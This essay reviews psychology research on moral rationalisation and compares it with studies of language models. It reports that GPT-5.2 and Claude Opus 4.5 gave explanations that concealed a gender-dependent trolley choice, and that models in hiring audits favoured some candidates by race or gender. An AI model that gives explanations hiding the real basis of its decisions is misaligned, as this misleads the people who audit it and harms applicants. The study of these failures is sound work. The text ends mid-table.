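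Psychologists disagree about how much principles contribute to moral verdicts. Lawrence Kohlberg, who studied how moral thinking develops from childhood, concentrated on the justifications people gave. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, point out that this approach assumes people reach their verdicts by reasoning from the principles they state. In 2001, Jonathan Haidt argued that a moral judgment usually comes first, as a quick intuition, and that conscious reasoning mainly supplies a justification afterwards. If he is right, people normally explain their moral views by rationalizing.

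### Moral dumbfounding

Haidt's best-known evidence is a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who have sex once while travelling in France. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy the experience, decide not to repeat it, and keep it secret, which makes them feel closer. In 2000, Haidt and two colleagues gave the story to students at the University of Virginia, and an interviewer argued against the students' reasons for condemning it. At first, 20% of the students said what the siblings did was OK, and by the end 32% did. According to Haidt, many people end up admitting that they can't explain their verdict but are still sure of it.

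Haidt and his colleagues used the term "moral dumbfounding" for holding on to a moral judgment stubbornly and with some puzzlement, without any reasons for it. A dumbfounded person isn't confabulating, because he admits that he has no reason. But if people keep a verdict after giving up every reason for it, the verdict probably never depended on those reasons.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, doubted that the students had run out of reasons. The story says nothing bad happened, but readers don't have to believe it. The researchers asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. These students accepted that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for them or the people close to them (20).

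The researchers then ran a version of Haidt's interview with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved of what the siblings did. The interviewer told 19 of these 21 that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none of them changed their verdict. Fifteen of the 21 chose a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, which made them dumbfounded by Haidt's standard. Yet at the end, all 21 still said they couldn't believe that the act would have no bad consequences.

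Some students gave up reasons that the interviewer's argument didn't address. Several had said that the siblings *could* have been hurt, and taking a risk can be wrong even if no harm results, just as drunk driving is reckless even when the driver gets home safely. Ten had said that incest breaks a moral rule, but seven of them later said they had no strong reason. When the interviewer pointed out such inconsistencies, most students said that they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to assume that no harm was possible, so the interview had changed what they were willing to say much more than what they believed.

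In a third study, Royzman and colleagues counted people as lacking reasons only if they accepted that the siblings' act was harmless and agreed that breaking a moral norm is wrong only when it harms someone. Fourteen of 53 students met both conditions, and only four of them disapproved of the act. In follow-up interviews, one of the four changed her verdict, another changed her principle, and a third explained that he had only meant that society disapproves, which left one of the 53 students dumbfounded.

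About 32 of the 39 students who had a reason to disapprove did so, compared with four of the 14 who had no such reason. This fits the view that reasons influence verdicts. But verdicts could also influence reasons, since someone who recoils from the story may expect the siblings to suffer because the act seems so wrong. Royzman and colleagues accept that this may happen, but maintain that a sincere belief in harm is still a reason. That is a fair reply to the claim that people have no reasons, but it doesn't refute Haidt's broader claim, because a person could sincerely hold a reason that the verdict had produced.

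McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, object that people can agree with a reason for a decision without having made the decision for that reason. In their example, Pat turns down a swim because it would be too much effort. When his friend adds that a surfing competition will make the place crowded, Pat replies, "Yeah exactly!" The crowd is a good reason not to go, but it wasn't why Pat said no, because he had already decided before his friend mentioned it.

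McHugh and colleagues gave the story of Julie and Mark to 110 people online. Twenty of them chose the answer that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. When the researchers excluded everyone who agreed with either of Royzman's two reasons, 14 people remained, and none was dumbfounded. When they then excluded only people who had both agreed with a reason and mentioned it earlier in their own words, 52 people remained, of whom eight (15%) were dumbfounded.

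One result supports the looser exclusion rule. Of the 22 people who finally said that there was nothing wrong with the siblings' behaviour, 12 had agreed with at least one of the reasons for condemning it, so agreement with a reason was evidently a poor guide to the verdict. But the rule may also count some people as lacking reasons when they just didn't write them all down. And the question about dumbfounding began by stating that the siblings had harmed nobody, so some people may again have thought that they couldn't cite harm as a reason. Under either rule, dumbfounding was far less common in these studies than one would infer from the original experiment, where 68% still condemned the act at the end.

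Whether people give reasons for a moral judgment also depends on the circumstances. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2023) report in *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* that people can be less likely to give reasons when their minds are busy with something else. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were less often at a loss for reasons when justifying a judgment of someone's character than when justifying a judgment of a harmless but offensive act. Some people who can't say what is wrong with an act may therefore have a clear view of what it reveals about the person who did it.

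### Principles that people follow but can't state

Cushman and colleagues criticize Haidt's method because the story of Julie and Mark is a single case, and a person's verdict on one case can't show which principle the person is following. Their alternative resembles an audit study. They wrote 18 pairs of life-and-death scenarios, with the two scenarios in each pair differing in one respect, and compared people's verdicts before asking for reasons.

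In one scenario, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar. The man's body slows the boxcar, which saves five people further down the track. Three other scenarios each change one feature:

- Jeff doesn't drop the man, but fails to pull a lever that would stop him from falling.
- Frank pushes the man off the bridge with his hands.
- Dennis pulls a lever to send the boxcar down a side track, knowing that the lever will also drop a man in its path there. He doesn't need the man to be hit in order to save the five.

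The comparisons test whether people think harm is worse when someone causes it by acting, by physical contact, or as a means to an end rather than as a side effect. The 332 participants rated each act from forbidden (1) to obligatory (7). Their average ratings differed in the expected direction for all 18 pairs, and 17 of the differences were statistically significant.

The researchers then showed participants some of the pairs they had judged differently, side by side, and asked them to justify the difference. The table shows how often their 526 answers had each feature. Some answers had more than one.

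| | Action or omission | Contact or no contact | Means or side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a reason that fitted their verdicts | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| Gave a reason that didn't fit | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Were unsure how to justify the difference | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| Denied that there was a moral difference | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| Blamed a slip or added facts to the story | 10% | 32% | 29% |

People had little trouble stating the principle about action, but most couldn't state the principle about means and side effects, even with both cases in front of them. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) studied this second principle, which philosophers call the doctrine of double effect, in a large sample recruited online.

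Physical contact is the closest parallel to race or gender. People could usually identify it as the difference between the cases, but many didn't want to defend it. One participant guessed that pulling a line had seemed more passive than pushing a man, then added that this was hard to justify. Others said they had clicked the wrong button, or they assumed facts that the story ruled out. People gave such explanations for 9% of the contact pairs they had judged, 9% of the pairs about means and side effects, and 5% of the pairs about action. If these had all been real slips, the rates should have been about equal. Cushman and colleagues conclude that some were confabulations.

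A correct answer is harder to interpret, because someone who sees two cases side by side can notice the difference and work out a principle then, without having used it to reach the original verdicts. Cushman and colleagues acknowledge that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming it.

### Tyrone Payton and Chip Ellsworth III

Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The motivated use of moral principles*, added race to this kind of dilemma to test whether people's views on two ethical theories depend on who the victim is. According to consequentialism, an act is right if it has the best consequences, so it can be right to kill one person to save many. According to deontology, some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when the consequences are better.

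The researchers first asked 238 students which facts about a victim should matter when deciding whether to harm someone for the greater good. 87% said race shouldn't matter, and 87% said the same about nationality, with no reliable difference between liberals and conservatives. But 62% thought the victim's age should matter.

In the first experiment, 88 students at the University of California, Irvine, read about someone who throws a large man in front of a trolley to save 100 people trapped in a bus. Half the students read that the man was Tyrone Payton and that the people saved were members of the New York Philharmonic, while the other half read that he was Chip Ellsworth III and that they were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The students rated whether the sacrifice was justified and moral. They also rated how much they agreed with general statements, such as that we should never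 violate certain core principles, even if the net result is better.

Liberal students were more consequentialist when Chip was the victim than when Tyrone was (p = 0.002). With Tyrone, they leaned more towards the principle that killing innocent people is wrong. More conservative students answered about the same in both versions. These are estimates for people one standard deviation to the left or right of the average student, who was left of centre, so some of the "conservatives" were probably moderates.

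Since the first experiment changed the race of both the victim and the people he died to save, the researchers ran another in which only the victim's name changed. Its 176 participants were students at Cornell and adults in a public area in Southern California. They read about throwing a fatally injured man off an overcrowded lifeboat to stop it from sinking. Again, liberals were more willing to sacrifice Chip than Tyrone (p = 0.02), and more conservative participants showed no reliable difference.

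The researchers asked the Californian adults whether they would have answered differently if the victim had been of another race, and 92% said no. As with the mock prosecutors, many of them may have been right. The name "Chip Ellsworth III" also suggests wealth, and liberals might have been less protective of a man from a privileged family whatever his race. A third victim with an ordinary white name would have helped to separate the effect of race from that of wealth.

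Liberals might also have believed, on reflection, that a Black man's life deserves extra protection because of past injustice. To test this, the researchers gave 38 students both versions of the trolley story, one after the other, in either order. Students who thought that race should count could have answered the two versions differently, but the answers were nearly the same. The correlation between the first and second answers was 0.98, and 24 of the 38 students gave identical ratings both times. When the researchers asked whether race should be a factor in such decisions, every student said no.

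The table shows the liberal students' average answers. Zero is the average for the whole sample, and higher numbers mean more support for sacrificing one person to save many.

| Victim in the first story | Answer to the first story | Answer to the second story |
|---|---|---|
| Tyrone Payton | −0.45 | −0.51 |
| Chip Ellsworth III | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Liberals who first read about Tyrone rejected sacrificing him, and then rejected sacrificing Chip too. Those who first read about Chip were more accepting of sacrificing him, and remained so when they read about Tyrone. The first name seems to have influenced which principle they adopted. They then applied the same principle to the second man, so their second answer would have looked impartial on its own.

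The evidence for their consistency is strong, but the evidence that the first name mattered in this experiment is weaker than the published result (p = 0.03) suggests. The analysis appears to treat the 76 answers as coming from 76 people, although each person's two answers were nearly identical. Counting each person once would roughly halve the test statistic, and the result would probably no longer be significant. The evidence for an effect of the name therefore comes mainly from the two earlier experiments.

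Conservatives could be selective too. In a study of 144 students early in the Iraq War, conservatives were more willing to accept civilian deaths when American forces killed Iraqis than when Iraqi insurgents killed Americans. Liberals showed no clear difference. The two scenarios differed in both attackers and victims, so the students may have been judging the two sides' causes as well as the value of the lives lost.

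Uhlmann and colleagues also tried to change people's preferences directly. They had 92 students unscramble sentences containing words linked to either patriotism, such as "flag", or multiculturalism, such as "diversity". Students who had seen the patriotic words were about 0.6 points more accepting of Iraqi civilian deaths than the others, on a seven-point scale, but were not more accepting of American ones. The experiment is a good test of whether a preference can cause people to adopt a principle, but the overall result was only borderline (p = 0.05).

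In all these experiments, participants rated principles that the researchers wrote, instead of giving reasons in their own words. The researchers also combined ratings of the particular sacrifice and the general principles into a single score, so we can't tell how much the names changed people's principles and how much they changed only the verdict on the case.

### GPT-5.2 and the rule against intervening

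Mayne and colleagues tested whether explanations help to predict decisions, and one of their dilemmas produced a similar conflict in a language model. GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a vehicle should stay on course and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course. Its stated reason was that the numbers were equal, so it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures". When the women were straight ahead and the men were to the side, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, which went against that principle.

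The women survived in both versions. The rule that GPT-5.2 cited is close to the principle about action and omission, which Cushman's participants stated most easily. The rule sounds reasonable, and someone who read only the first answer would have had no reason to suspect that gender was involved. All five models that used the explanation to predict the second answer got it wrong.

Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same dilemma, which makes pure chance a less likely explanation for the pattern. But each model answered each version only once, and Mayne and colleagues chose the example because it was striking. Repeating both versions many times would show how often the verdict depends on gender, and how often the rule against intervening appears only when it saves the women.

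This looks a lot like the behaviour of the liberal students, who supported the rule against killing more strongly when it protected Tyrone. GPT-5.2 gave its two answers separately, so the fairer comparison is with the students who saw only one version. Students who saw both versions stuck to their first answer. Giving GPT-5.2 both versions in one conversation, in each order, would test whether it also sticks to the first principle it states. If it did, its consistency would be no more evidence of impartiality than the students' was.

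Names and other personal details can probably affect models' moral verdicts more widely. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Sorin and others that found that socio-demographic details can affect models' moral judgments. To match the Payton experiments fully, researchers would also have to measure which principles the models endorsed for each victim.

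### Reasoning before and after the verdict

If Haidt is right about people, the reasons they give after a verdict may differ from those that led to it. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) compared the reasoning language models gave before deciding with the explanations they gave when they decided first. They used 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, varying the number of people in each group and their age, gender, fitness and social status. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into 16 types, eight consequentialist and eight deontological.

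The researchers measured the balance by subtracting the share of deontological reasons from the share of consequentialist ones. When models reasoned before deciding, the balance was 0.052, meaning about 53% of the reasons were consequentialist. When they explained afterwards, it was 0.230, or 61.5% consequentialist. The reasoning before a decision was therefore close to evenly split on average, although the abstract describes it as mostly deontological. It did lean towards deontology in dilemmas about gender, where about 57% of the reasons were deontological before the decision and 50% after it.

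The decisions changed as well. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, the models scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first. They therefore gave more consequentialist reasons when they decided first, even though they made the most obvious consequentialist choice, saving more people, less often. This is possible because the classification also counts reasons such as a person's future contribution to society as consequentialist, so a model can give a consequentialist reason for saving one doctor instead of five criminals.

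Samway and colleagues suggest that models which decide first may rely on learned associations between kinds of people and then build a justification. That would be rationalization in Haidt's sense. But the models made different decisions in the two conditions, so their reasons would be expected to differ anyway. A closer test would use only the dilemmas where a model made the same choice in both conditions, and check whether its reasons still changed.

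The way the reasons were sorted is also debatable, as the researchers acknowledge. For instance, they treat "save the vulnerable" as deontological, although someone might want to save vulnerable people because of the consequences. Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels agreed fairly well with human labels on a sample of answers, so its labeling errors are a smaller concern than the choice of categories.

Reasons written before a decision seem more informative about it than reasons written afterward. For example, models that often cited the number of lives also tended to save the larger group, and such links were generally stronger when the reasoning came first. However, these are correlations across models, so they don't show that a reason determined any particular decision.

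### High-minded reasons

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, used Kohlberg's theory of six stages of moral reasoning to examine the reasons 13 models gave. People at the first two stages think about punishment and self-interest, those at the middle two about what others expect and what the rules require, and those at the last two about abstract principles such as universal rights. The models answered six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and Kohlberg's story of Heinz, who must decide whether to steal a drug to save his dying wife. Other models assigned each answer to a stage.

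Stages five and six accounted for 86% of the models' answers. The researchers put the usual figure for people at about 20%, with about half at stage four. The models' average stage ranged only from 5.28, for a dilemma about stolen food, to 5.61, for the trolley problem. Asking the models to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference.

Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that post-training has taught models to sound like mature moral thinkers without the development that normally comes first. Their results fit that idea, but the dilemmas are a poor test of it because they are among the most discussed in philosophy and psychology, and the models' training text probably included many sophisticated answers to them. New dilemmas, or everyday ones that philosophers have ignored, would show whether the models use the same lofty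 language when they have fewer answers to imitate.

The researchers also found "moral decoupling" in some models, which gave reasons from stages five and six but chose actions that fitted stages three and four better. The gap was widest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and narrowest for large models trained to reason at length. Across all the models, reasons and choices were fairly strongly associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1).

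Kohlberg's stages describe how someone reasons, not which option they pick. Two people at very different stages might both refuse to steal the drug, one out of fear of prison and the other because of a considered view about property. Assigning a stage to a choice therefore requires a judgment about what people at that stage would do, and the apparent gap may come partly from that judgment. GPT-5.2's answers about the vehicle are clearer evidence of a mismatch, because its second choice broke the specific rule it had given for the first.

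### Similar verdicts with different motives

Some researchers have compared people and models more directly by giving them the same moral cases. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) uses the case of a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models and two groups of people (867 in all) rated the doctor's moral character and possible motives from 1 to 6.

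The models' average ratings of the doctor's character correlated strongly with people's ratings, at 0.90 to 0.95 in the main comparison. Each correlation is based on only four averages, one for each thing the doctor might do, so it is weak evidence by itself. The table shows how the ratings changed when the doctor reported the fraud instead of staying silent.

| Rating | Change among people | Change among the five models |
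|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acted from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanted to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Acted from self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wanted to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought better of a doctor who reported the fraud, but they didn't think the doctor was more eager to help others, and they were more likely to suspect hostility. Every model rated the doctor who reported it as more eager to help. People who suspected hostility also tended to have a lower opinion of the doctor's character, and this link was significantly weaker in four of the five models.

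Comparing only the verdicts would have missed these differences. The differences don't show that the models reached the verdict from different motives, because each respondent rated character and motives together, and either rating could have influenced the other. The models' ratings were also often at the top of the scale, which can weaken the links between ratings. But using the scale differently wouldn't easily explain why reporting the fraud raised every model's ratings of helpfulness and left people's unchanged.

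Sauter and Schirmer also found both similarities and differences between people and models when they added details to dilemmas about breaking moral rules. One detail spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another vividly described the victims' suffering, and a third turned strangers into the reader's own family. Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. So did the 132 people who judged 20 of the dilemmas. Turning strangers into family had the largest effect on people, at 12 points, and spelling out the benefits had the smallest, at 8, whereas most models responded most strongly to the benefits.

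Models that agreed with people more often on the original dilemmas also didn't always respond more like people to the added details. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small open model, agreed with people on only 35% of the original dilemmas, but its responses to two of the three details were among the most human-like. Many people would defend these details as relevant, unlike a victim's race. The experiment therefore shows that context can change models' verdicts in partly human ways, but it doesn't show that models' stated reasons leave out an influence the models would call irrelevant.

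### How the human experiments might turn out with models

The whistleblower and rule-breaking dilemmas have been the closest matches so far, because people and models judged the same material. GPT-5.2's change of principle only resembles the Payton experiments, and the shift in reasons found by Samway and colleagues only resembles Haidt's theory. Researchers could easily give models the other human experiments, but have reasons to expect different results.

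Cushman's participants followed the distinction between means and side effects without being able to state it. A language model has probably been trained on many philosophers' discussions of that distinction, so it might state the distinction fluently even if its verdicts didn't depend on it. A good explanation from a model would then be even weaker evidence that it was following the principle than one from a person, and only the matched pairs could show whether it was.

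A model interviewed about the siblings Julie and Mark might also change its verdict well before it ran out of reasons for it. None of the students Royzman and colleagues interviewed gave up their verdict when the interviewer argued against it, although most gave up their reasons. But in Wu's experiment on swapped choices, most models abandoned a choice when told that the alternative was much better.

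## Whether remedies for biased human judgment work on models

If models arrive at neutral reasons in the way people do, remedies that make people's decisions fairer should also work on models. But hiding every trace of an applicant's race would stop any decision-maker from using it, even a simple points formula, so its success wouldn't show that people and models work alike. Committing to hiring criteria in advance is a better test, because it should help only if the bias works by changing the criteria.

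### Committing to criteria first

In the third study of *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen found that discrimination disappeared when participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender.

Fixing the criteria changed whom people picked, which shouldn't have happened if the shifting criteria were only an excuse, so they probably helped to cause the decision. But participants who had told a researcher what mattered may have stuck to it to avoid looking inconsistent, even if the criteria would otherwise have been only an excuse.

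The bigger problem is that the original bias did not reappear in a much larger experiment. *Creative destruction in science* (2020), by Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, combined the first police-chief study with a later one by Uhlmann and Cohen. Men slightly favoured the female applicant, women had no consistent preference, and participants overall didn't adjust the criteria to suit either sex. Those who considered themselves highly objective did tend to adjust them, but in the woman's favour. Of 194 researchers who forecast the results, 184 expected the male participants to discriminate against women.

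Attitudes may have changed in the intervening 15 years, or the original results may have been flukes, since the samples were small. Participants who had taken part in similar studies before were also more likely to favour the woman, so some may have been trying not to look sexist. Models that suspect they are being tested raise a similar worry. The team didn't repeat the commitment study, so the evidence that commitment reduces bias in hiring still comes from one small experiment.

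Commitment has worked in at least one other setting. Tierney and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people judged the methods of scientific studies comparing day care with care at home. People usually thought better of a study's methods when its results agreed with what they already believed. Committing to criteria first removed or at least weakened this tendency. So commitment can stop people from shifting their standards, although judging a study differs from judging an applicant.

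Nobody seems to have published a test of this remedy on language models, though it would be easy to run one. Before showing a model any applicants, researchers could ask it how much experience, education and skills should count for the job, then include those weights in every prompt. They could also have the model score each qualification separately and use an ordinary program to calculate the weighted total, so that the model couldn't change the weights.

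Bias could still enter through the scores. Suppose the weights are 60% for experience and 40% for education, and a model reads the same résumé under two names. It scores the education 7 out of 10 both times, but the experience 8 under one name and 6 under the other. The totals are 7.6 and 6.4, so with a cut-off of 7, only one gets an interview.

The existing evidence suggests that models both change how much each criterion counts and interpret the same facts differently, depending on the candidate. Wang and colleagues found that models gave skills more weight for Black candidates than for white ones, which fixed weights should prevent. But fixed weights would not have stopped Claude Sonnet 4 from reading one military career as transferable under the name Tamika and as a drawback under the name Todd. A rule that leaves nothing to interpret, such as a maximum debt ratio for loans, would do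 more to prevent that kind of bias. If fixed weights alone removed a model's bias, that would be good evidence that its bias, like the one Uhlmann and Cohen reported, came from shifting the criteria. If they didn't, the bias might lie in how the model reads the application, or the model might have ignored the weights.

### Having to justify a decision

Psychologists have often tested whether people judge more carefully when they expect to justify themselves to others. In 1999, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed these experiments and found that the effect depends heavily on the audience and on when people learn about it. People became more self-critical when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would answer to a well-informed audience whose views they didn't know and who cared about how they had reached their judgment. They tended to move towards the audience's view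 when they knew it, and mostly looked for better defences if they had already made up their minds.

A 2015 study by Emilio Castilla also provides some evidence from a real workplace. It examined performance-based pay for almost 9,000 employees of a large company. At first, women, ethnic minorities and employees born abroad received smaller rewards than white American-born men with the same job, manager and performance rating. The gap shrank after the company made managers accountable for these decisions and made the decisions more transparent. Because the company introduced both changes together and the study had no comparison company, it is hard to say how much accountability contributed.

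The nearest equivalent researchers have tried on models is asking for a rationale. In the Singapore résumé study, Tan and colleagues ran every comparison with and without asking the model to explain itself in two or three sentences before giving its verdict. With the explanation, the average gap between the win rates of the best- and worst-treated groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points. When the models scored résumés separately, the gap in how often groups got the highest score for a job rose from 6.3 to 7.2 points. Some models became fairer and others less fair, and the increases could easily be due to chance.

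The same study also measured how often each group reached the top score for a job. A model that ignored the added hobbies and languages would give every version of a résumé the same score, so every group would share the top score for every job. The average group reached the top score for about 30% of jobs without a rationale and 24% with one. This measure counts any reaction to the added details, whichever group they suggest, so the drop may only mean that writing about a résumé makes a model respond more to everything in it, without making it more biased towards a particular group.

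Rationales did remove the racial gap in one of Karvonen and Marks's experiments, until the researchers told the models to be highly selective. So a rationale sometimes helps, but an employer couldn't rely on it.

This is weaker evidence against the human analogy than it looks, because a request for a rationale lacks most of what made accountability work on people. The request mentions no audience, and nobody will challenge the answer. One of the anti-discrimination instructions used by Karvonen and Marks is closer to accountability, since it tells the model that every decision should be one that can be "explained, justified, and defended by the demands of the role." Their main results average over four instructions, so they don't show the effect of this one.

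A fairer test would be to tell a model that an expert with unknown views will review how it reached its decision, sometimes before it sees the résumé and sometimes after it decides. In people, the early warning should improve the decision, while the late one should improve only their defence of it. The same difference in models would support the analogy only weakly, because a late warning can't change a decision the model has already written down, so only the early warning is informative.

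### Instructions not to discriminate

In 2023, Alex Tamkin and colleagues gave a model short scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, and found that telling it not to discriminate was effective. Karvonen and Marks used four instructions, one of which came from that study. It forbids discrimination in favour of historically disadvantaged groups as well as against them, and warns of legal consequences. The other three were a short reminder of the law, a request to check for hidden assumptions, and a long statement on fairness that rejects favouring candidates of any race.

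These instructions seemed to work when the prompts were simple, but the models favoured Black candidates and women once the prompts included realistic details about the employer. For Mistral Small 24B, the published figures count against the explanation that the model took "don't discriminate" as an invitation to help disadvantaged groups. Two of the four instructions explicitly ruled out favouring those groups. The model's racial gap averaged 11 percentage points over all four, and the largest gap for any single instruction in the whole study was about 15. Even if the two less explicit instructions had both produced gaps of 15 points, the other two would still have averaged about 7.

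The instructions may still have helped, but every prompt contained one, so we can't tell how large the gaps would have been without them. The gaps were small in the simple tests, but we can't be sure the instructions were the reason, because the open models accepted nearly everyone in those tests.

Warnings have had mixed results with people as well. In the mock-jury experiments, one instruction eliminated the effect of race, while another left a gender bias in place and led participants to write more elaborate justifications. Warnings could fail for different reasons in people and models. A person who hasn't noticed a bias doesn't know what to correct. The same might be true of a model, or a few lines of instruction might have little influence in a prompt that also contains pages about the company's culture. Moving the instruction to the end of the prompt, or repeating it there, would help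 test the second explanation.

An instruction that only partly works can also make auditors' work harder. If models respond to it as they did to the instruction to ignore hints in the experiments by Luo and colleagues, an employer may get somewhat fairer decisions but less honest explanations.

### Removing names from applications

Several governments have tried hiding applicants' identities from human recruiters. Parts of the city administration in Gothenburg, Sweden, used anonymous applications. Olof Åslund and Oskar Nordström Skans reported in 2012 that this made women and people of non-Western origin more likely to get an interview. Women also received more job offers, but people of non-Western origin did not.

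A French trial had the opposite result. Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon (2015) studied firms that had volunteered for a programme in which the public employment service randomly sent them résumés with or without names. Firms that received anonymous résumés were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates. The researchers offer two explanations. Firms that volunteer may already treat minorities well. And an employer who knows that an applicant belongs to a minority may make allowances for a weak point in the résumé, such as a gap in employment, but can't do so when the résumé is anonymous.

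In 2017, the Australian government's behavioural economics team asked more than 2,000 public servants to shortlist imaginary candidates for a senior job. Women and minority candidates were shortlisted more often when their names were visible. Because the vacancy wasn't real, the public servants may have been more generous to these candidates than they would be in actual hiring.

Whether anonymity helps a group thus depends on whether the earlier bias favoured that group. Most of the American audits found that recent models favour women and Black candidates, so effective anonymisation should reduce those candidates' success, as it did for minorities in France. An employer who wants identical treatment would count that as the remedy working.

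Removing identifying details from a résumé will work only if the model can't infer them from what remains. In the Singapore study, Tan and colleagues tested how well Gemini 3 Flash could identify a candidate's ethnicity and gender as they added details to a résumé without a name. The table gives its F1 scores, which account for both missed and mistaken identifications, with 1 being a perfect score.

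| Personal details in the résumé | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| All of these and hobbies | 0.97 | 0.98 |

An applicant's languages were enough to reveal ethnicity, while gender became clearer as several weaker clues were combined. Human volunteers who saw all the details did about as well as the models, scoring 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender. The researchers had chosen stereotypical details, and ordinary résumés would probably reveal less. But an employer who deleted everything in the table would also lose information that matters for some jobs, such as whether the applicant speaks Tamil.

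Colleges can have the same effect. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni technology network to anonymous résumés. Two of the colleges, Howard and Morehouse, are historically Black, and the other two, Georgetown and Emory, are mostly white and in the same cities. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. A college also suggests things other than race, such as prestige, so this alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race.

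Applicants increasingly use language models to write their résumés, and the models' wording can add clues about the applicant that weren't in the facts. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) paired each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company with 40 names and had each model write the resulting 1,200 résumés in German. They then deleted the names and personal details, replaced gendered job titles with a common form, and trained a simple statistical classifier to guess from the remaining words whether the name had been male or female. The classifier was right 82.5% of the time for résumés by GPT-4o-mini, 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67.0% for Qwen3-8B, compared with 50% by chance. Its guesses about whether a name was German or Turkish were close to chance.

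Much of the difference was in the word for a specialist. The models tended to call women *Fachkraft*, which is gender-neutral, while GPT-4o-mini preferred *Fachmann*, literally "specialist man", for men. The researchers had merged *Fachmann* with its female form *Fachfrau* but left *Fachkraft* separate, so the classifier could still use the choice between *Fachkraft* and the merged term to infer gender. Merging all three would remove this clue, although other words might take its place. Leininger and colleagues also stress that a recoverable gender doesn't prove discrimination. They didn't test whether a screening model would treat a *Fachkraft* differently from a *Fachmann*.

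When anonymisation fails because of such clues, we learn that the application still contains the information, but we learn little about how a model uses it. Anonymisation would fail for the same reason with a human recruiter who noticed the mosque volunteering.

### Running the case again with the cue swapped

Hiring audits swap names to measure bias, but an employer could also do it to correct a decision. A recruiter who had just read a résumé under the name Todd couldn't judge it afresh under the name Tamika. A model can, in a new conversation. If *S* is the model's score for a résumé *x*, the employer can average the scores for the two names:

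$$\bar S(x)=\frac{S(x,\text{Tamika})+S(x,\text{Todd})}{2}$$

The average is the same whichever name the applicant really has. If an application scores 8 under the name Tamika and 6 under the name Todd, the applicant gets a 7 either way. With yes-or-no decisions, the employer could have a person review every case where the two answers differ. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in nearly 12% of the pairs in Gao and colleagues' audit. At that rate, a person would have to review about one application in eight, and the reviewer might be biased too.

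The swap corrects only for the details the employer changes. If the résumé under the name Todd still lists Howard University, the model may respond to the college in both versions. To change every possible clue, the employer would have to rewrite the résumé, and each rewrite risks also changing the applicant's qualifications.

Averaging the two scores removes the effect of the name by arithmetic, whatever process produced them, so its success would be no evidence about whether that process resembles a human one.

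### Editing the model's representation of race and gender

Karvonen and Marks went further and changed the models' internal calculations, using a method called affine concept editing. At each layer, a model represents a token as a long list of numbers, called its activations, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The points for text about white applicants and text about Black applicants tend to lie in slightly different parts of this space, and the direction from one part to the other is associated with race. Affine concept editing moves every point to the same neutral position along that direction and leaves the rest of its position unchanged.

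To find the direction at a given layer, the researchers averaged the model's activations over texts about one group and over matching texts about the other. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number in the result by how much it normally varies, so that a few naturally large numbers wouldn't dominate. Then they scaled the result to a length of 1. Call this direction *u* and the two averages *r*₊ and *r*₋. The neutral position *b* is halfway between the positions of the two averages along *u*:

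$$b=\frac{\langle r_+,u\rangle+\langle r_-,u\rangle}{2}$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, which gives a point's position along *u*. The edit then replaces each activation *v* with

$$v'=v-(\langle v,u\rangle-b)\,u$$

The term in brackets is the point's distance from neutral, and the formula moves the point back by that distance. The researchers did this for race and gender together, at every layer and for every token.

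Here is an example with two numbers instead of thousands, both of which normally vary by the same amount. Suppose the average is (6, 2) for texts about white applicants and (2, 5) for texts about Black applicants. The difference is (4, −3), which has a length of 5, so *u* is (0.8, −0.6). The averages lie at 3.6 and −1.4 along this direction, and the midpoint *b* is 1.1. Now the model reads one résumé under two names:

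| Name on the résumé | Activation | Position along *u* | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | (7, 1) | 5 | (3.88, 3.34) |
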